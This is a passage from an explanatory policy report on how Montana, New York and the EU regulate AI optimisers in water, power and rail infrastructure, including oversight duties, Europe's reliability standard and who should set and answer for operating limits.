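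News reports described the decision as a requirement to report twice a year, but Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, points out that the order sets only the two November filings. Regular reports would therefore seem to need a further step by the commission. Regular reporting matters because AI systems change. If a supplier updated its model every month, even a twice-yearly inventory would miss about five updates between reports. Ampyx Cyber adds that a utility usually knows less than the supplier about an agent the supplier controls.

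The order covers far more software than Montana's act. In the definition Walton quotes from the order, an AI system is a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. The definition doesn't mention learning, so it could include a conventional solver that schedules pumps. It also includes advisory tools, so the inventory would have to list them as well as programs that control equipment directly.

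However, the order places no requirements on the AI itself. A utility that has no way to override its AI can comply by reporting that fact. The order does not require utilities to get approval before deploying a system, and it does not apply to railways or traffic lights. The inventory may also omit the most useful information about an optimiser, which is its constraints. Ampyx Cyber's account of the required contents does not include them. "Reduce electricity costs" is a complete description of a pump scheduler's objective, but a regulator also needs to know the lowest pressure the scheduler may allow and whether that limit is a hard constraint.

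The filings could still lead to limits. The commission plans to compare the utilities' rules with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI, and to consider them in light of each utility's legal duty to provide safe and reliable service. Arizona's regulator is at an earlier stage. One of its commissioners opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI in March 2026, and a workshop was due in October.

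### The EU's duties for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on AI that it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system qualifies if it is a regulated product that needs a safety assessment by an outside body, or a safety component of such a product. A system also qualifies if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the act. For infrastructure, the annex lists AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

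Suppose a company sells a learned program that opens a relief valve when it predicts dangerous pressure in a water main. This is a safety component. In the act's 2024 text, the company, as the provider, must manage the program's risks throughout its life:

1. It identifies the foreseeable risks of normal use, such as a pressure surge that the program fails to predict.
2. It estimates how serious those risks are, including under foreseeable misuse. A utility might, for example, set the threshold too high to avoid false alarms.
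3. It collects data after the sale and looks for risks that it missed.
4. It takes measures against the risks, tests the program against criteria set in advance, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The company must also design the program so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They also need a stop button, or something similar, that halts the system in a safe state. The utility must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. As the experiments on automation bias showed, meeting these requirements does not guarantee that people will catch the program's mistakes.

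Montana's original bill required operators to consider the disruption from stopping the AI, whereas the AI Act requires the system to halt safely. The bill also required a plan for running the facility without the AI. The AI Act lists backup plans only as one way to make a system robust. Under Annex III, infrastructure providers normally check their own compliance without an outside assessor.

### The new dates

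The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. The new dates are in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview its research service updated in October 2026.

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the matching parts of the act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

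The 2024 text also exempts most systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A private water company that installs its AI before December 2027 may therefore avoid the duties for years. But high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

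### Whether an optimiser counts as a safety component

Most optimisers in power, water and transport exist to save money, energy or time. The July amendments make it harder to classify them as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component because, according to its recitals (the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose), the old one risked covering more systems than the danger justified. An AI now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended "solely" for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not have a safety function.

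The Commission's draft guidelines, published seven weeks before the EU adopted the amendments, take a similar position. The law firm Cuatrecasas summarises them as requiring that infrastructure AI directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, they exclude systems that optimise performance, efficiency or cost and have no direct protective function. A pump scheduler that minimises the electricity bill would therefore be excluded, even if it controls the pumps without human supervision.

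The first of two complications is the word "solely". If the provider advertises that the scheduler saves electricity and also keeps enough water in the tanks for firefighting, the program arguably has a safety function, because the second purpose reduces a risk to people and property. Since the classification depends on the provider's stated purpose, a provider could avoid the duties by advertising only the savings, without changing the program. K-water's dosing system would be a difficult case if a European utility used it, because it saves chemicals but also helps make water safe to drink.

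The second complication is what happens if the optimiser fails. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's draft also treats a system with no safety purpose as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health, safety or property. A scheduler that drained a city's tanks during a large fire would seem to fit that description. The July recital narrows the meaning of a safety function but does not address failures, so there is a tension between the narrower meaning and the draft's treatment of failures.

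An optimiser that only saves energy will probably fall outside the infrastructure list, but its operator has a much better case if a separate protection layer would stop a malfunction from hurting anyone. Without that layer, the optimiser's failure could directly endanger people. The European Commission acknowledges that its draft guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the act. McCann FitzGerald warns that a system outside the infrastructure list may still be high-risk under the rules for products.

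### How the AI Act treats railways

Annex III lists road traffic but not rail. The 2024 act instead places the EU's law on railway interoperability in Section B of Annex I, its list of product laws. The duties on risk management and human oversight do not apply directly to products covered by Section B laws, but the Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new railway rules about AI safety components.

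An AI that detected obstacles for a driverless train would therefore have to satisfy railway law, and the AI Act would affect it only through later changes to that law. This avoids overlapping safety checks, and railway law is already strict. Dispatching software would probably not count as a safety component in any case, because separate equipment prevents collisions.

### Four programs at one water utility

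The table applies the laws to the same utility to make their differences easier to see. It assumes that a private company runs the waterworks, that New York's order names the company, and that the company installs each program after the EU's duties begin.

| Program | Montana's act | New York's order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver that schedules pumps | Outside, because it does not learn | Probably in the inventory | Probably outside |
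| Learned scheduler that controls pumps to save electricity | Needs a policy if its decisions are "consequential" | In the inventory | Probably outside, unless its failure would endanger people |
| Chatbot that suggests schedules to operators | Probably outside | In the inventory | Probably outside |
| Learned program that opens a relief valve at dangerous pressure | Needs a policy if its decisions are "consequential" | In the inventory | High-risk |

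Neither Montana's act nor New York's order would require the company to be able to switch off any of the four. The EU would clearly require this only for the program that opens the relief valve. Yet the learned scheduler makes far more decisions, and a relief valve can't refill a tank that the scheduler has run too low. In all three places, the company could also let the scheduler treat minimum pressure as a soft constraint without breaking these particular laws, unless EU courts decide that a dangerous failure is enough to make the scheduler high-risk.

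## Who should set the limits

The laws in Montana, New York and the EU leave most operating limits to the company that runs the plant. Someone still has to decide how low the pressure on the hill may fall, or how many hours of power cuts a country should accept. That could be operators, AI suppliers, engineering standards bodies, regulators, legislatures or the people who depend on the service. Each knows something the others don't, and several would gain from having the limits set a particular way.

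The US Department of Homeland Security has tried to divide the work through a framework published in November 2024, which covers 16 sectors and five stakeholder roles, according to HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*. But a list of roles doesn't establish who makes the final decision on a particular limit.

### Technical limits and limits that share out a cost

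Some limits look purely technical. How hot a power line may run depends on its metal, the weather and the height of the trees below, none of which a vote can change. Other limits determine who bears a burden, such as how long drivers on a side street must wait or which district loses power first. Having engineers set the first kind and elected bodies the second would be convenient.

But a safety margin also costs money. In the earlier example of a city with two 100 MW lines, imported electricity was €50 per megawatt-hour cheaper than local electricity. If engineers raised each line's limit by 10%, the city could import 10 MW more and save €500 an hour, or €500,000 a year if the old limit restricted imports for 1,000 hours. Suppose the hotter lines also raised the yearly chance of a serious fire from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. On average cost alone, the change would be worthwhile unless a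 fire did more than about €560 million of damage. But the whole city would share the saving, while the people living beneath the lines would bear the added fire risk. Engineers can estimate the probabilities, but they have no special expertise in judging whether that exchange is fair.

Most limits therefore involve both a factual question about what happens at each setting and a judgement about which outcomes are acceptable. One test for such a judgement is whether two engineers who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about the limit. They would hardly disagree about banning conflicting green lights, because nobody gains from a collision, but they could easily disagree about a two-minute cap on the side street's wait or about how reliable a railway's brakes must be.

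Setting the limits is easier to leave to the operator when the operator keeps the savings and bears most of the risk, as Google did in its data centres. When other people bear the risk, engineers can set out several options and their consequences, as researchers did at Lake Mendocino, and a body accountable to those people can choose among them.

### Operators and AI suppliers

Operators are best placed to know their plant. An outsider could not have listed the 83 constraints in the 2022 cooling tests. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, points out that general guidance on AI risk needs tailoring for operators with unusual needs or few resources. This supports leaving the details to operators, but a small waterworks that can't apply general guidance may also struggle to write good limits itself.

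The main objection to letting operators set their own limits is that a utility keeps the saving from a tighter margin while its customers bear the risk. Operators also see little beyond their own equipment, as the disconnections in Spain and Virginia showed.

AI suppliers know what data they trained the model on, how it behaved in tests and what changed in the latest version. Suppose a supplier has tested a pump scheduler only on days when a town used less than 50,000 cubic metres of water. The supplier is best placed to warn that the scheduler should not control the pumps when daily demand reaches 60,000. But the supplier may not know about the hospital on the hill, and it can sell more copies if it declares a wider range. A utility could therefore let the supplier narrow the range in which the AI operates, but never widen it.

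IBM's *DHS*, a technology supplier's summary of the American framework, says that both developers and operators should prepare for incidents, and that there should be transparent ways to track AI decisions that could affect essential services. Pendleton and colleagues note that prominent AI laboratories have themselves suggested more oversight and regulation.

### Standards bodies, regulators and legislatures

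A standards body can pool experience from hundreds of plants, so no utility has to discover every failure for itself. ANSI's *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure* argues that power grids and water treatment plants already use AI but lack a shared, reliable way to assess its risks. ANSI coordinates American standards, so it has an interest in more being written, but the railways' difficulty in verifying learned software shows that the gap is real.

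Standards committees are well suited to deciding how to test whether a limit holds. They have a weaker claim to decide how much risk a town should accept, because its residents didn't elect them and rarely attend their meetings. They can also be slow, as the delay to the EU's duties for high-risk AI showed.

Regulators can demand information from every company in a sector, compare the answers and penalise those that break the rules. They can also coordinate settings between companies, which no single operator can do. A post on the trade site Energy Central points out that NERC both drafts the mandatory cybersecurity standards for the North American grid and audits compliance with them. The post predicts that industries without such rules, such as manufacturing, will write their own through industry bodies.

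The weakness of this approach is that a regulator may not have the staff to enforce its limits. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* warns that a system can appear governed on paper while depending on institutions that falter under stress. Suppose two inspectors oversee 300 water utilities and each can visit 45 a year. Each utility would get a visit about every 40 months. If its supplier updated the AI monthly, the program would change about 40 times between visits.

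Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide who bears a cost, because voters can remove their members. They can also make a private company pay for a fallback it would rather not maintain. But a legislature can't revise the minimum level of a water tank every time a town grows, and industry can persuade it to drop a duty. Legislatures are better placed to decide who sets each limit and what they must publish, and which risks nobody may impose on the public.

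Some limits may be better set by the EU and others by individual countries. Eurelectric (2026), which represents Europe's electricity industry, argues that the EU should act only where member states can't achieve the objective well enough themselves, but accepts a central body for cross-border issues. Voltage limits are a good candidate for common rules, since rising voltage in Spain cut off Portugal within seconds. The acceptable amount of power shortage is easier to leave to each country, as EU law does.

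### Europe's reliability standard

A reliability standard is the number of hours a year in which a country accepts that electricity supply may fall short of demand. EU law bases it on two figures. The cost of new entry is what a megawatt of additional capacity costs per year, and the value of lost load is what customers lose when they don't receive a megawatt-hour they wanted. Leaving aside the cost of running the new capacity,

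accepted shortage = cost of new entry / value of lost load

If an extra megawatt of capacity costs €60,000 a year and each megawatt-hour of unsupplied electricity causes €20,000 of losses, the accepted shortage is 3 hours a year. The extra megawatt supplies one more megawatt-hour in each hour of shortage. In a country that expected 5 hours of shortage, it would avoid €100,000 of losses and be worth buying. It would avoid only €40,000 if the country expected 2 hours, which is less than it costs. The standard therefore also limits spending. EU Monitor describes it as a limit on subsidising spare capacity that costs more than it benefits society.

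If operators had to cut 5% of demand during the three hours of shortage and rotated the cuts evenly, each customer would lose power for an average of nine minutes a year, not three hours. But the standard is an average over many years, so one 30-hour shortage every ten years would also meet it.

Several bodies share the decision. ACER's *Decision No 23/2020* (2020) explains that ENTSO-E, the association of grid operators, drafts the method and submits it for approval to ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators. Each government, or an authority it names, then sets the standard. ACER (2026) repeats that every member state may choose its own level of security.

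The result depends heavily on the inputs. ACER (2024) reports that the choice of method for estimating what consumers would lose can by itself change the value of lost load by a factor of five. The table shows how such a change would affect the standard.

| Yearly cost of 1 MW | Lost load valued at €10,000/MWh | At €20,000/MWh | At €50,000/MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60,000 | 6 hours | 3 hours | 1.2 hours |
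| €158,000 | 15.8 hours | 7.9 hours | 3.2 hours |

The higher cost comes from figures for a large gas plant in Belgium in ACER's *Public consultation on economic input data for European electricity system modelling* (2026). The plant would cost €1,328 per kilowatt to build and €44 per kilowatt a year to maintain, with investors earning a 5.8% return. Spread over an assumed life of 20 years, that comes to about €158,000 per megawatt a year. If investors wanted 8%, the cost would be about €179,000 and the accepted shortage at €20,000/MWh would rise from 7.9 hours to 9, so the assumed return affects how often people may lose power.

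Countries have not applied the method consistently. Kapeller, Kulawik and colleagues (2026) found substantial departures from it in the 13 member states they studied. ACER published its own cost figures for every member state in July 2026, partly to make the figures comparable.

ACER's *€11 billion spent EU-wide on fragmented electricity security-of-supply support in 2024* (2025) reports spending that comes to about €24 for each person in the EU. Power cuts averaged less than two hours in 2024, and none resulted from inadequate supply. The spending may have prevented shortages, or some of it may have been unnecessary. The reliability standard covers only shortages of supply, so it did not address the excessive voltage behind the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

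### Whose losses the average undercounts

The value of lost load usually averages very different losses. Suppose 100 households use the same amount of electricity, and a lost megawatt-hour is valued at €10,000 for 99 of them and €500,000 for the other, where someone depends on a ventilator. The average is €14,900, which allows a shortage of about 4 hours at a capacity cost of €60,000. A standard set for the ventilator household would allow about 7 minutes. Building enough power stations to meet that standard for everyone would be a poor use of money when a backup battery could protect the household, but under a standard based on the average, nobody has a reason to supply the battery.

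Surveys can also understate the harm to people with little money. One way to estimate the value of lost load is to ask people what they would pay to avoid a power cut, but a poor household may offer less than a rich one even if the cut would harm it more. People's answers about losing power for an hour are also a weak guide to how much three days without heating would harm them, as the deaths in Texas showed.

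*Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, by the economics consultancy NERA, used a survey of this general kind, in which people state their preferences. It estimated the value of lost load at £23,271 per MWh, almost the same as the £23,575 that an earlier study found in 2011 (in 2025 prices). NERA warns that this headline figure would hide some of the study's important findings.

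If an optimiser allocates power cuts, these errors could determine who loses power. Suppose two neighbouring countries are short of electricity, and a program shares out the cuts to minimise the total value of lost supply. If one country values a megawatt-hour at €10,000 and the other at €50,000, the program will cut as much as it can in the first country before cutting anything in the second. Yet the two populations might suffer equally from losing the same amount of electricity, and the fivefold difference might come entirely from the survey methods.

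### Involving the people served

Fernando Barrio, writing for Imagining the Digital Future, argues that societies should treat AI as infrastructure "subject to democratic design". The argument for this is practical as well as moral, because people who live with a system know things its engineers don't, as the team at Lake Mendocino found with the campground.

The public may have little say even where a consultation is open to everyone. ACER's consultation on the cost of new capacity ran for six weeks in 2026 and drew 28 participants. Eleven were grid operators or their association, six were electricity generators and two were bitcoin organisations. No consumer group took part. The cost of gas turbines is a specialist subject, so this is weak evidence about consultations in general. Still, those costs help determine how many hours of shortage consumers must accept.

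A survey like NERA's reaches people who would never answer a consultation, but it collects their preferences as data for a calculation and doesn't let them decide whom the limit should protect.

People may also find it easier to judge a result than an objective. In 2017 Boston's school district used an algorithm from researchers at MIT to plan new school starting times. Its aims included later starts for teenagers and cheaper bus services, which are hard to oppose in the abstract. Parents protested when they saw the new times for their own children's schools, many of them much earlier, and the district dropped the plan. The protest came late, but the district had at least published the timetable before using it. A city choosing an objective for its traffic lights could likewise show residents how long traffic on each street would wait under each option.

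When the public helps set the limits, a majority can neglect a minority as easily as an optimiser can. If every driver in the earlier traffic example voted, the 1,440 on the main road would outvote the 24 on the side street. A city would still need a cap on waiting times that a local majority couldn't remove. There is also little evidence that participation produces better objectives for infrastructure, so cities that try it should measure the results.

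### The case against more limits

Every limit that changes an optimiser's choice reduces the saving. *AI for the Grid*, by the American think tank CSIS, expects AI tools to lower costs and improve performance for grid operators, utilities and consumers, although it also expects new risks. Slower adoption can also harm reliability. Entergy Louisiana's automatic system, for example, would probably have prevented fewer outages if a long approval process had delayed it.

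*Critical Risks*, published in March 2024 by the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, objects to building AI rules on existing infrastructure policy. It warns that such rules could cover far more than intended, fail to set priorities and threaten innovation, and advises against rushing while AI is still new.

The cost of a limit varies greatly, so it has to be worked out case by case. Suppose a waterworks serves 100,000 households and spends €2 million a year on electricity, and AI would cut that bill by 5%. If keeping a larger reserve in the tanks halved the saving, it would cost each household 50 cents a year. Most people would probably pay that for a better chance of having water during a fire. The N-1 rule in the city example cost €2,500 an hour, which is a much stronger reason to look for a cheaper limit.

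Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) respond to the worry about scope. They argue that AI can handle uncertainty it can represent statistically, but struggles with cascading failures and crises that go beyond its training assumptions. They therefore propose bounded autonomy, with four modes of oversight that depend on the task's complexity, the level of risk and the severity of the consequences. Under this scheme, a program that predicts which pump needs maintenance would face fewer restrictions than one that opens valves.

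Rules also become outdated, particularly those that name a technology. A requirement to keep pressure above a certain level applies equally whether a fixed rule, a conventional solver or a neural network controls the system. But the required level can become outdated too, as Lake Mendocino's rule curve did. An expiry date forces someone to review a limit, although a regulator with two inspectors could not review many.

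In a paper the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues argue instead for applying proven ways of reducing the risks of new technology to AI in infrastructure now, before the changes become too expensive. American utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The paper addresses its recommendations to federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies, so it does not rely on any one of them alone.

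The paper also stresses that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. Suppose a grid operator uses an AI in a distant data centre to help restore power after a blackout. If the data centre has fuel for 8 hours and the blackout lasts 12, the operator will lose the AI before power is restored. *From Code to Concrete*, a separate article by Kolasky, one of the paper's three authors, calls for mapping, strengthening and stress-testing the systems on which AI depends.

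The Mercatus Center's warning about haste is most persuasive against detailed rules on how to build a model, and less persuasive against a duty to keep a working fallback. A legislature can repeal that duty if it proves unnecessary, but a utility that has removed its manual controls and lost the staff who used them may need years to replace both.

### Who answers for a wrong limit

Suppose a utility lets its AI drain a water tank to 1.5 metres, and firefighters run out of water because they needed 2 metres. The AI stayed within the limit, so the fault lies with whoever chose 1.5 metres. That might be the utility, a regulator that approved the figure, or an AI supplier that recommended it. If the tank fell below 1.5 metres because the AI failed to enforce the limit, the supplier would bear much more of the blame.

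The utility is the best first target for a claim, because it chose to use the AI, keeps the savings and is the only company the customers deal with. It can then try to recover the money from the supplier, but its contract may make that difficult. Suppose a supplier sells the same scheduler to 200 utilities and limits its liability to €50,000 for each. A shared fault that cost every utility €1 million would do €200 million of damage, but the supplier would pay at most €10 million. If preventing the fault cost €15 million, the supplier would save money by leaving it in place, though it might still fix it to protect its reputation.

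Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three legal changes to hold AI companies accountable for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. He writes about AI agents in general, but the same incentive applies in a waterworks. Liability also has limits, because a small supplier could go bankrupt long before it had paid €200 million, and a court can award money only after the harm has happened.

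The law that protected Wivenhoe Dam's public owner lets public authorities make difficult decisions without fearing a lawsuit over every reasonable mistake, but it left the flood victims without damages from the owner. If a government accepts a risk to some people for everyone's benefit, it could compensate them from public funds without requiring proof of negligence. The compensation would then appear in a budget, giving the government a reason to compare its cost with the savings.

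Lawmakers and courts also have to decide how far obeying an official limit protects a company from liability. If it gave complete protection, a utility that discovered the tank needed 2 metres would have little financial reason to say so, but if it gave none, the utility would have less reason to follow the limit at all. A reasonable compromise is to treat compliance as evidence of care, but not as a defence for a company that knew the limit was wrong. This requires the utility to record who set each limit, on what evidence, and who has since questioned it.
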